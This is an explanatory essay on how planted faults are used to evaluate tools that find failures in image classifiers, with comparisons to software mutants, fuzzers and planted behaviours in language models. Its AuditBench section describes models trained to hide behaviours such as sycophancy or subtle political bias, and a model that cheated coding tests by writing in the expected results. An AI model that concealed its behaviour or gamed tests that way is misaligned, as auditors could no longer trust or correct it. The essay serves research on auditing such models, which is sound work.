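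The score also ignores images ranked below tenth, so a tool can get a perfect score by finding only a small part of a fault. Plumb and colleagues found this problem in examples published by Eyuboglu and colleagues. The known slices were people wearing glasses, people with brown hair, and smiling people. Domino returned men wearing glasses, women with brown hair, and smiling women. All of those images belong to the known slices, but a user might wrongly conclude from them that the classifier has a gender bias.

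### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

Plumb and colleagues designed their scores to catch reports that are too narrow. They start with blindspot precision, the share of a whole reported slice that belongs to a known slice:

$$\text{BP}(R_k,T_m)=\frac{|R_k\cap T_m|}{|R_k|}$$

A report "belongs to" a known slice if this share reaches a threshold $\lambda_p$. Blindspot recall is then the share of the known slice that all such reports cover together:

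$$\text{BR}(T_m)=\frac{\left|\left(\bigcup_{k:\ \text{BP}(R_k,T_m)\ge\lambda_p}R_k\right)\cap T_m\right|}{|T_m|}$$

The tool has found the fault if this recall reaches a second threshold, $\lambda_r$. The discovery rate and the false discovery rate are then:

$$\text{DR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{BR}(T_m)\ge\lambda_r\right]\qquad \text{FDR}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mathbb{1}\left[\max_m \text{BP}(R_k,T_m)<\lambda_p\right]$$

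The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a classifier has one fault, which covers 100 images, and a tool reports three slices that share no images. Both thresholds are 0.8.

| Report | Images in it | Images from the fault | Blindspot precision | Belongs to the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | Yes |
| B | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | Yes |
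| C | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | No |

A and B together cover 36 + 50 = 86 of the 100 images, so the recall is 0.86 and the tool has found the fault. The discovery rate is 1. One report in three is false, so the false discovery rate is 0.33.

This result depends heavily on the thresholds. If the tester raises $\lambda_p$ to 0.85, B no longer belongs to the fault. The recall falls to 0.36, the discovery rate drops from 1 to 0, and two reports in three are false, although the tool has reported the same images. Precision-at-10 has no such threshold. Four images in A are outside the fault, so at least six of its top ten must belong to it, and the score is between 0.6 and 1. But a tool that reported A alone could get the same score while leaving out 64 of the fault's 100 images.

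Plumb and colleagues set the precision threshold at 0.8 because a user must work out what the images in a report have in common, and wrong images make that harder. Requiring only better-than-chance precision would allow very noisy reports. They cite published results for George, an earlier slice discovery tool, in which as few as one in seven images in a reported slice belonged to the true slice.

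They also let several reports count together. A user who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the classifier fails on zebras. Plumb and colleagues found that some tools did well only with this allowance. The allowance assumes that the user makes the connection. It would also let a tool score well by splitting a fault into many tiny, pure pieces, which is another reason to limit the number of reports, as they did by allowing only ten.

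### Why the false discovery rate needs every fault

Report C counts as false only because the tester believes the classifier has one fault. Suppose the other 16 images in C all belong to a second fault that nobody planted or noticed. C's precision for that fault is 16/20, or 0.80, so C is a correct report and the false discovery rate falls from 0.33 to zero. The discovery rate may also change. If the second fault covers 100 images, C includes only 16% of them, so the tool has found one fault out of two.

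The tester can rule out such a second fault when using SpotCheck's artificial images, but not when using photographs. Plumb and colleagues therefore report both rates for SpotCheck but only a discovery rate for the COCO photographs, and that rate counts only the faults they planted.

Their false discovery rates are also lower than the formula alone would suggest. A tool that has to return ten slices for a classifier with one fault will usually add some useless ones at the end, so Plumb and colleagues count false reports only among the top-ranked reports needed to reach the discovery rate. In the example, C would count if the tool ranked it first but not if the tool ranked it last. They also leave out every classifier in which the tool found nothing, because it is unclear where to stop counting. This matters most for weak tools, since a tool that finds nothing in half the classifiers and returns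 ten useless reports for each of those could still have a false discovery rate close to zero.

### Merged and partly found faults

Suppose a classifier has two faults of 50 images each, and a tool puts all 100 images into one report. Every image in the report belongs to a true fault, but the precision for each fault is 0.5. With a precision threshold of 0.8, the tool finds neither fault and its only report counts as false. With a threshold of 0.5, the report matches both faults and covers them completely, so the tool gets a perfect discovery rate. Neither result shows that the tool located the errors but failed to separate them. A user looking at the mixture might not recognise either fault.

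Plumb and colleagues examined the faults that each tool missed on SpotCheck and sorted the images in them by what had gone wrong.

| Tool | Not in any report | In a correct report that covered too little | In a report that merged faults | In a report with too many unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 0% | 57% | 42% |
| Spotlight | 13% | 46% | 33% | 4% |
| Domino | 0% | 38% | 36% | 24% |
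| Barlow | 2% | 15% | 39% | 44% |

Spotlight searches an embedding for a compact region where the classifier's errors are large. Barlow splits the images with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the embedding.

All four tools often merged separate faults. To find out whether the embedding caused this, Plumb and colleagues looked at ten classifiers for which PlaneSpot had merged faults especially badly. For eight of them, a person could easily see the faults as separate groups in PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, so the clustering step had caused the merging.

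The second column shows that when Spotlight missed a fault, its correct reports still covered 46% of that fault's images on average, while PlaneSpot's covered none. A lower recall threshold would therefore raise Spotlight's discovery rate but do little for PlaneSpot's. A tester can avoid depending on one threshold by publishing the recall for each fault or by showing how the discovery rate changes with the threshold.

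### The published scores

Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Domino in 2022 and tested it on 1,235 settings, each of which combined a dataset, a trained classifier and at least one known error slice. Of these, 984 used natural images, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier tools. The researchers also scored Domino's descriptions of the slices in natural images. Its first choice among thousands of phrases was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% of settings with rare subclasses, 41% with correlations and 39% with noisy labels.

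In the same study, Eyuboglu and colleagues included a simple baseline that sorts images by their true class and the classifier's prediction, without clustering. On natural images with planted correlations, it beat Domino on precision-at-10. When a classifier relies on a planted attribute, most of its mistakes are on images that break the pattern, so a plain list of mistakes consists largely of the known slice. A high score on such a fault therefore doesn't show that a tool can group errors by what they have in common. Testers should include this baseline, which takes almost no compute.

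Plumb and colleagues then tested four tools on 100 SpotCheck classifiers, each with one to three planted faults. They repeated the test on COCO, using the 65 classifiers that had learned all their planted faults. They also ran a smaller test on OpenImages, another large photograph collection, where the faults were failures on particular kinds of bird. They loosened the thresholds for photographs because the task is harder.

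| Tool | SpotCheck, discovery rate | SpotCheck, false discovery rate | COCO, discovery rate | OpenImages, discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| *Thresholds (precision, recall)* | *0.8, 0.8* | *0.8* | *0.5, 0.5* | *0.5, 0.3* |

The tools scored lower on COCO than on SpotCheck even though the COCO test was easier, so their performance fell by more than the difference in scores. Scores on OpenImages were higher than on COCO, but that test was easier still. For example, if a tool reported 60 images and 30 of them came from a fault that covers 100 images, this would count as a discovery on OpenImages but not on SpotCheck or COCO. The top three tools on OpenImages are also too close to rank, because their scores are within 0.05 of one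 another and each has a standard error of 0.04 or 0.05.

The next large comparison returned to Domino's benchmark. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, introduced a tool named MCSD, which looks for images that have high error and are also close neighbours in an embedding. They compared it with three earlier tools on the benchmark's 886 public settings, all of them natural images. These are the precision-at-10 scores, as percentages:

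| Tool | Correlation (520 settings) | Rare subclass (118) | Noisy labels (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

PlaneSpot, which had led on both SpotCheck and COCO, came last for every kind of fault.

Yu and colleagues also calculated average precision, which combines the precision at many cut-offs instead of stopping at ten. For noisy labels, MCSD's score was 60.6% on precision at ten but 38.4% on average precision, and Domino's was 51.7% and 31.3%. The order of the tools hardly changed, but the top ten images made the slices look better than they were as a whole.

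Many of the benchmark's settings list more than one error slice, and Yu and colleagues also found that the classifier did better on some of these slices than it did overall. A planted correlation may explain some of these cases, because it produces two groups of exceptions and the classifier may fail on only one. For example, if chest drains accompany collapsed lungs in the training data, a classifier might miss collapsed lungs without drains but correctly recognise healthy lungs with them. A tool that left out the second group would be right but would lose marks on the benchmark. Yu and colleagues therefore scored only the worst slice in each setting.

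That decision makes their scores hard to compare with the original ones. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that tools generally did worse on rare subclasses than on the other two kinds of fault, but when Yu and colleagues tested Domino, it did better on rare subclasses than on correlations. Which faults are hardest to find can depend on how the tester scores the tools' output.

In 2026, Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE, their tool for classifiers that predict named concepts before the label, on four datasets with two known error slices each. In Waterbirds, the slices are land birds against water and waterbirds against land. In MNIST-Sum, where the classifier adds two handwritten digits, they planted both slices. They coloured 90% of the images of two ones red, so that the uncoloured pairs became one error slice, and made pairs of twos rare to create the other.

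Whole-slice precision is the share of the whole matched slice that came from the known slice, which is blindspot precision without a threshold. The table gives precision-at-10 first and whole-slice precision second, for classifiers that learned the concepts before the classes.

| Tool | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
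| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| George | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| K-means | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.08 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

HiBug2 describes the images with attributes and checks the classifier on combinations of those attributes, while k-means is an ordinary clustering method that doesn't use information about errors.

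In the Waterbirds column, Domino and CB-SLICE have almost the same precision-at-10, which measures only the top ten images. But 70% of the images in CB-SLICE's matched slices came from the known slices, compared with 17% of Domino's, so a user who scrolled past the first few images in Domino's report would soon see images from outside the known slices.

One weakness of whole-slice precision is that a slice of only three images gets a perfect score if all three belong to the planted fault. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may favour many small slices over a few large ones. They consider this desirable because a broad fault may contain several narrower ones, such as blond men who are young and blond men with rosy cheeks. Their argument is fair if a person goes on to examine each small slice, but weaker if the user wants to know how far the fault extends. A tester can measure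 that by reporting recall as well.

CB-SLICE also had the advantage of grouping only the images that the classifier got wrong, which has little to do with concepts. Konforti and colleagues suggest that this is probably why it did so well. As with the simple baseline in Domino's benchmark, discarding the correct predictions may remove most images outside the known slices. Comparing CB-SLICE with k-means run on only the misclassified images would show how much the concepts add.

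### Why the rankings change

Domino, PlaneSpot, MCSD and CB-SLICE each came first overall in the study that introduced it. PlaneSpot fell from first to last in a different test, which is the clearest case of a ranking that depends on the test. The fall has several possible causes.

PlaneSpot came last, but the version Yu and colleagues tested differed somewhat from the one Plumb and colleagues designed. PlaneSpot normally uses the classifier's own embeddings, whereas Yu and colleagues gave every tool CLIP embeddings, which contain no information about the classifier. PlaneSpot's only information about the classifier's errors was therefore the confidence score that it adds to each image.

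A tool's score can depend substantially on the embedding it uses. When Plumb and colleagues replaced Domino's CLIP embeddings with the classifier's own on SpotCheck, Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80 and its false discovery rate fell from 0.07 to 0.02. It then performed as well as Spotlight. They suggest that CLIP, which learned from images on the web, is better suited to photographs than to SpotCheck's coloured shapes.

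PlaneSpot might have done poorly on Domino's benchmark even with the classifier's own embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino on natural images with both the classifier's embedding and CLIP's, and precision-at-10 was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP's. The gap was much smaller for correlations, probably because a classifier has to represent an attribute it relies on but may not separately represent a subclass it has rarely seen. The same reasoning could explain why PlaneSpot did well on SpotCheck and COCO, where the classifier had to recognise the mislabelled groups.

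The number of planted faults also affects a tool's score. As Plumb and colleagues increased the number from one to three on SpotCheck, every tool's discovery rate fell and the false discovery rates rose. Part of this may be due to how SpotCheck generates faults. Each additional fault has to resemble the earlier ones more closely, which may make tools more likely to merge them. But discovery rates generally fell on COCO too, even when all the faults were broad.

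The number of faults planted in a classifier can change which tool scores better. On COCO, Domino found more faults than PlaneSpot when the classifier had a single broad fault, and PlaneSpot did better when there were several. Plumb and colleagues note that Domino's benchmark plants only one fault per classifier, which favours Domino over PlaneSpot. A developer who expects a classifier to have many faults should give more weight to tests that plant several.

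Narrow faults are harder to find than broad ones. SpotCheck defines each fault by five to seven features, and each extra feature roughly halves the number of images that fit. Barlow, Domino and PlaneSpot found fewer faults as the number of features rose, but Spotlight did not. On COCO, all four did worse on narrow faults than on broad ones.

The kind of feature that defined a fault also affected how well the tools found it. All the tools had trouble with faults that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which used the classifier's own embedding, were less sensitive to the choice of feature than Domino and Barlow, which used embeddings from other networks. A benchmark with many faults of one kind can therefore favour a tool for reasons that won't apply to another classifier.

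### Settings that need known faults

Every tool has hyperparameters, which the user sets before running it. Domino's main one is $\gamma$, the weight on labels and predictions relative to appearance. PlaneSpot has a similar weight on the classifier's confidence, Spotlight has a minimum slice size, and Barlow has a maximum depth for its decision tree. Plumb and colleagues tuned these on 20 SpotCheck classifiers separate from the 100 in the main test.

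| Tool | Worst setting tried | Best setting tried | Score on the 100 new classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Spotlight | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Domino | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Barlow | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

With a poor setting, PlaneSpot would have scored below a well-tuned Domino. Comparing a new tool that its inventors have tuned carefully with older tools left at their default settings can therefore produce almost any ranking. Every tool also scores 0.05 to 0.09 lower in the last column than in the one before it. Some of that drop may be chance, but a drop is expected when a tester picks the setting that happened to work best on 20 classifiers. Testers should report only scores from classifiers they did not use for tuning.

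Average scores can also hide differences between settings. Spotlight found 88% of the faults in the tuning set with a minimum slice size of either 0.01 or 0.02, but in the main test the two settings differed in how well they found faults of different breadth. Plumb and colleagues conclude that a single setting may not be able to find all the faults in one classifier.

Tuning requires known faults, and someone diagnosing an ordinary classifier has none. They could plant faults in similar classifiers, trained on the same kind of images, and use the setting that works best on those. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead advise adjusting $\gamma$ by eye, lowering it when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does not do badly on them. This is easy, but the user then decides what a good report looks like while searching for one. Running the tool at several settings fixed in advance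 and keeping all the reports avoids this, but leaves more reports to check.

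## Whether results on planted faults carry over to natural ones

A tool's score on planted faults matters to a developer only if it predicts how the tool will do on natural faults, which arise in ordinary training without anyone intending them. The prediction depends on a short argument:

1. The tool finds planted faults.
2. Planted faults resemble natural ones in the respects that affect detection.
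3. Therefore the tool finds natural faults.

The tests in the previous section support the first premise. They offer little support for the second, because testers planted most of the faults in them. At least six respects matter:

| Respect | Planted faults in published tests | Natural faults |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Almost 0% accuracy in SpotCheck, a correlation of 0.98 in UMO's gender test | Often partial, like the drop in AUC from 0.94 to 0.77 for collapsed lungs without drains |
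| Size | Large enough for the tester to measure | Possibly a handful of images |
| Number | Usually one to three per classifier | Unknown |
| Visibility | Smiles, lipstick, striped squares | Anything from a chest drain to a faint difference between scanners |
| Origin | Wrong labels or deliberate selection of images | A side effect of how someone collected the data |
| Annotation | A label exists, because the tester needs one to plant the fault | Often no label, as with chest drains |

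Most of these differences make planted faults easier to find. A strong fault in a large group gives a slice discovery tool many errors to cluster. Using annotated attributes helps tools that name failures from a candidate list, because an attribute that someone has already labelled, such as smiling, is probably on the list. But a planted fault can be harder to find than a natural one, as SpotCheck's coloured shapes may have been for Domino.

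SpotCheck's faults are a particular concern because they were planted by mislabelling. Plumb and colleagues report that the trends they found on artificial images also hold on COCO's photographs, but they planted the COCO faults by mislabelling too. Their comparison supports extending the results from artificial images to photographs, but it doesn't show whether the tools behave the same way on natural faults, where nobody has mislabelled a group and the classifier may never have learned to recognise it.

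To test the second premise directly, researchers need a collection of natural faults to compare with the planted ones. Software researchers have such collections because developers keep records of the bugs they fix.

### Small artificial faults in programs

Nobody knows all the faults in a large program, so researchers often judge a test suite (a collection of automatic checks) by planting faults of their own. They create mutants, copies of the program with one small change, such as a "less than" turned into "less than or equal to". A good test suite should detect many of these mutants.

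*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared about 230,000 mutants with real faults in five Java programs. The researchers searched the programs' histories for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. Of 1,179 candidates, they kept the 357 faults they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that differed only in the test that exposed the fault. If mutants resemble real faults, the suite with the extra test should also detect more mutants.

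The extra test detected additional mutants for 73% of the real faults. It detected none for the other 95, which Just and colleagues examined by hand. They concluded that better rules for making mutants could cover 32 of these faults, but they found no suitable rule for the remaining 63, about 17% of all the real faults. Most of those 63 involved an incorrect algorithm, which a small change to a correct program does not imitate.

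Some of the agreement arose because a test that runs more of the program tends to catch more faults of every kind. The suite detected more mutants in 94% of pairs when the extra test ran new code, and in 59% when it did not. Slice size could mislead a tester in the same way, since a tool might find both planted and natural faults merely because both cover many images. The tester should therefore compare faults of similar size.

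Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. For 182 of the 194 real faults they could analyse this way, the suites that caught the fault detected significantly more mutants than the suites that missed it, even after controlling for how much code the suites ran. Scores on artificial faults were therefore a useful guide to which suites were better, although the artificial faults did not represent every kind of real fault.

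The faults without an artificial counterpart limit what a score can predict. Let $u$ be the share of natural faults that resemble nothing the tester planted, $p$ the tool's discovery rate on planted faults, and $q$ its unknown discovery rate on the unfamiliar ones. Even if the other natural faults are exactly as easy to find as the planted ones, the overall discovery rate is

$$\text{DR}_{\text{natural}} = (1-u)\,p + u\,q, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1$$

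With $p = 0.9$ and $u = 0.17$, the tool could find anywhere from 75% to 92% of the natural faults. With $u = 0.5$, the range is 45% to 95%. The value of $u$ for image classifiers is unknown. The 17% figure applies only to these Java programs and mutants, and it comes from faults that developers had noticed and could trigger with a test, so it may be too low for faults that nobody has noticed.

How the faults are planted also matters. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, concluded that mutants resemble real faults but that faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. All their real faults came from one program. According to Just and colleagues, Namin and Kakarla later repeated the work with a different tool for making mutants and found only a weak correlation on that program.

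### Synthetic bugs and the tools that search for them

A fuzzer is a closer parallel to a diagnosis tool than a test suite is, because it searches for failures that nobody has specified rather than running checks written or generated in advance. It feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs and records which ones make the program crash.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs containing planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. A system called LAVA had planted most of the bugs. It finds part of the input that the program barely uses, then adds code that crashes the program when that part has a particular value. In the simplest case, the value is a single number written into the program.

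A tool can exploit this method of planting bugs. In one set of experiments, AFL, a popular fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted bugs. When Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the constants in each program, it found 655, because the list contained many of the numbers that trigger the crashes. The list would be much less useful for finding real bugs, which usually depend on more complicated calculations.

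A planted fault with a complicated definition can still be easy to find. LAVA's developers tried to make its planted bugs harder to find by requiring three input values to satisfy an equation such as $xy - z = C$. Some fuzzers set $x$ and $y$ to zero, leaving only $z$ to solve for.

The programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported bugs that nobody had planted, and the fuzzers found none of them. This result overstates the fuzzers' weakness, because most of these bugs corrupt memory without reliably causing a crash, and Bundt and colleagues had not switched on the software that detects such corruption. Another 17 were in a network tool called tcpdump and required command-line options that the tests never used, so no input could have triggered them.

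The position of the bugs in the code is better evidence of a real difference. Bundt and colleagues examined three programs that contained both planted and natural bugs. Of the 204 planted bugs, 172 were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reach within an hour. But two known bugs in a program called file, neither of which needed the memory detector, were at least two functions away from that code.

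LAVA inserts bugs along the path a working input takes through a program, so the bugs are close to familiar code. This ensures that some input can trigger each bug, but it also makes the bugs easy to reach. Testers of diagnosis tools face a similar trade-off, since the methods that reliably plant faults tend to produce the ones a classifier learns most easily.

Another reason for the difference is that developers had been fuzzing file for years, so they had probably already fixed its easier bugs. Similarly, if a developer has repeatedly diagnosed and repaired a classifier, its remaining faults could be the ones that earlier tools missed.

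A comparison between fuzzers can also change when the bugs are real. *Industrial Oriented Evaluation of Fuzzing Techniques* (2021) reports that QSYM, a fuzzer that works out which inputs will satisfy a condition in the code, detected 82 times more planted bugs than AFL on a LAVA benchmark. On the real bugs in a Google test suite, QSYM's detection figure was only 26%. LAVA's bugs are conditions of the type that QSYM is built to solve, so they exaggerate its advantage.

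### Planted behaviours in language models

Researchers now plant faults in language models too, to test tools that look for hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and another on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models readily admitted what they had learned, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it, also in two ways. One method gave the model examples of answers that revealed nothing, and the other also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Combining the planting and concealment methods produced four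 versions of each behaviour.

An investigator agent, itself a language model, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent used either ordinary conversation alone or one of 12 additional tools, and repeated each audit 16 times.

The average success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and received only examples of concealment. It was 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and received both examples of concealment and penalties. The behaviours and the underlying model were the same, so the training method caused the difference.

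The training method also affected which tools seemed useful. Some tools read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This table shows how the agent's average success changed when it received one of them:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Examples of concealment only | Penalties for revealing it as well |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Up 6.7 percentage points | Down 3.5 points |
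| From conversations | Almost unchanged | Down 3.8 points |

A tester who used only the version in the top left would conclude that these tools help, while one who used either version on the right would conclude that they do harm. Tuning may explain some of this difference, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models that had all received examples of concealment only.

Another possible explanation is that some training methods plant a stronger behaviour, which is easier to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) addresses this by comparing models that show the planted behaviour equally strongly. One tool for describing activations still performed very differently depending on the training method. Two classifiers with planted faults may likewise have the same accuracy gap but differ in how hard they are for a tool to diagnose, so matching the gap is not enough to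 make a comparison fair.

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced relevant evidence when tested alone but did not help the investigating agent reach the right answer. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool identified features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, a summary accurately described a model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but the agent mistook the enthusiasm for flattery.

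Other tools distracted the agent. One altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the model often reported faults it did not have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5% without the tool to 22.3% with it. Precision-at-10 has a similar limitation for slice discovery, because it measures whether the right images appear in a report but not whether a user will work out what those images have in common.

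### Traces left by the planting itself

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found one reason planted behaviours can be too easy to detect. They studied 33 language models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow subject. Some had learned false facts about baking cakes, for instance, and others had been trained on risky financial advice.

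They gave each model and its original version the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, which had nothing to do with the subject. They then calculated the average difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five positions in the text:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a piece of text, $N$ is 10,000, and $h_j$ is the activation at position $j$ in the fine-tuned or original model. Translated into words, this difference often pointed to the subject of the training. Adding a multiple of it to the model's activations made the model write text similar to its training data, even in response to unrelated requests.

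An investigator agent with this information identified the general subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that lacked it but could ask the models 50 questions. But Minder and colleagues found little or no trace in models with broader training for conversation. A tool that relies on such traces could therefore score very well on planted behaviours and fail on those that emerge from ordinary training.

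They suspected that the trace appears because every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that carried the trace with the original model's values. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their training data, and two of the three did better on unrelated text, as expected if the trace were a form of overfitting.

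Minder and colleagues weakened the trace by mixing unrelated text into the training data. One unrelated example for every ten on the subject weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the added text made one small model learn the false facts less well. They recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the intended behaviour.

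Image classifiers with planted faults may not have this trace, because their training data usually includes many ordinary images. Planting can still leave other traces, which a tester can look for by comparing the planted classifier with a control model trained on correct labels. If striped squares form a tight, separate cluster in the planted classifier's embeddings but not in the control's, the mislabelling created that cluster. A slice discovery tool will find it, but a natural fault might not produce one.

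Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose a wider set of checks for language models. A planted model should show the intended behaviour, keep its general abilities, and have outputs and activations that look natural. They compared several training methods on models with demographic biases in medical reasoning, and found that these measures tracked how well an investigator agent recovered the biases. For an image classifier, a tester could also measure how similar the planted model's embeddings are to those of an ordinary classifier.

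### What planted faults can still establish

Planted faults are still informative, most of all when a tool fails to find them. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) describes the same reasoning in software testing, where a set of tests that misses artificial bugs is expected to miss real ones too. Likewise, a diagnosis tool that can't detect a smiling bias with a correlation of 0.98 is unlikely to detect the same bias at 0.3.

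This minimum test works only if the planted fault is at least as easy to find as the natural one. That assumption is safe when the two differ only in strength, but less safe when they involve different kinds of images, as Domino's trouble with coloured shapes suggests. The hand-planted program faults that seemed harder to detect than real ones are another reason to doubt the assumption.

Planted faults also let a tester change one factor at a time, and a factor's effect can carry over to natural faults even when the tool's score does not. A tool that finds 80% of planted faults can be expected to find 80% of natural ones only if both kinds are equally easy to find. Predicting that it will find a smaller share when a classifier has more faults only requires the effect to have the same direction for both kinds. SpotCheck's discovery rates did not carry over to COCO, but on both, tools generally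 found a smaller share of the faults as their number rose.

Even these effects need checking, because Spotlight was worse at finding narrow faults than broad ones on COCO but not on SpotCheck. Bundt and colleagues nevertheless defend synthetic bugs as a low-effort way to compare fuzzers on a large scale, and they suggest using them to map the conditions under which particular fuzzers fail. Testers can use planted faults in classifiers to do the same for failure-finding tools.

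### Ways to narrow the gap

A tester can plant faults involving the same attribute by several methods to see whether a tool's success depends on the method. For example, one classifier might learn a correlation between smiling and gender, while another learns from mislabeled examples of smiling women. Results for each method should be reported separately, as in AuditBench, because an average would hide that a tool succeeds with only one method. If the ranking of the tools changes with the method, the test gives little basis for predicting which tool will do best on natural faults.

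The planted faults should also include weaker ones. Documented natural faults can guide how strong and how large to make them. In the X-ray collection, for instance, the classifier still detected many of the collapsed lungs without drains, which made up only 20% of the collapsed lungs in the test set. A planted group with almost 0% accuracy does not resemble that fault well.

The most direct evidence comes from natural faults documented without the tool under test. The chest-drain fault is a good candidate because a radiologist noticed it by looking at the classifier's mistakes. The tester must first confirm that the classifier being used has the fault, because another classifier trained on the same data may not. The tester should also check whether the tool could have found the fault, as the fuzzers' failure on tcpdump shows. The images need to include enough untreated patients, and if the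 tool names failures from a candidate list, the list needs an entry for drains. If the tester has to add that entry, its absence from the original list should be reported as a result.

Documented faults are few, and they are probably more noticeable than those that remain unknown. Statistically, finding three out of three documented faults is no stronger evidence than finding three out of three planted ones. A tester can learn more from each documented fault by planting a matching one. In the drain example, the tester would train a second classifier on X-rays in which drains do not predict a collapsed lung, with enough untreated collapsed lungs mislabelled to produce the same accuracy gap on the same group of images. If the tool finds the planted fault but repeatedly misses the natural one, its scores on mislabelled X-rays are too optimistic. If it finds both, and does so for several other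 matched pairs, the tester has direct evidence that results on planted faults carry over to natural ones, at least for faults of that kind.

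## What agreement between methods shows

A tester can also run several tools on the same classifier and check whether they report the same failures. This requires no known faults, so it works on an ordinary classifier. Agreement is weaker evidence if the tools could all have made the same mistake.

### Three diagnoses of one classifier

Wang and colleagues made this check for UMO. They trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs on AFHQ, a collection of animal face photographs, and planted no bias in the classifier. They then diagnosed it twice with UMO, once using a generative model called StyleGAN and once using a diffusion model, which makes an image by gradually removing noise. They diagnosed it a third time with ZOOM, the earlier tool that requires a user to supply the attributes.

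| Attribute reported | UMO with StyleGAN | UMO with diffusion | ZOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye colour (green, or two different colours) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vertical pupils | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dark fur | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pointed ears | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long whiskers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Collar | Yes | Yes | No |

The two UMO runs picked the same six attributes from a list of 88. Wang and colleagues concluded that UMO's diagnosis is robust to the choice of generative model and consistent with earlier work.

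Chance can't explain the match between the UMO runs. If both had picked six attributes at random, each attribute in the first list would have had a 6 in 88 chance of appearing in the second. The expected overlap and the number of possible lists are

$$6\times\frac{6}{88}\approx 0.41 \qquad\qquad \binom{88}{6}\approx 542\text{ million}$$

Two random lists would therefore share fewer than one attribute on average, and they would match completely about once in 542 million tries.

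These figures slightly overstate how surprising the agreement is, because Wang and colleagues counted green eyes and eyes of two colours as one attribute. If the 88 candidates amounted to 22 groups of four similar ones, a complete match would happen by chance once in 74,613 tries, which is still very unlikely. ZOOM's agreement is harder to judge because ZOOM scores only the attributes the user enters. If a user entered ten attributes, including all six of UMO's, six chosen at random would include an average of 3.6 of UMO's, so sharing four would be unremarkable.

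Beating chance only rules out random noise. A random error would probably produce a different answer in each run, but an error in a component that all the runs use could produce the same wrong answer every time. The three runs have a lot in common:

| Component | UMO with StyleGAN | UMO with diffusion | ZOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | StyleGAN | Diffusion | StyleGAN |
| Check that the animal's class stays the same | CLIP | CLIP | CLIP |
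| Check that the image keeps its structure | SSIM | SSIM | SSIM |
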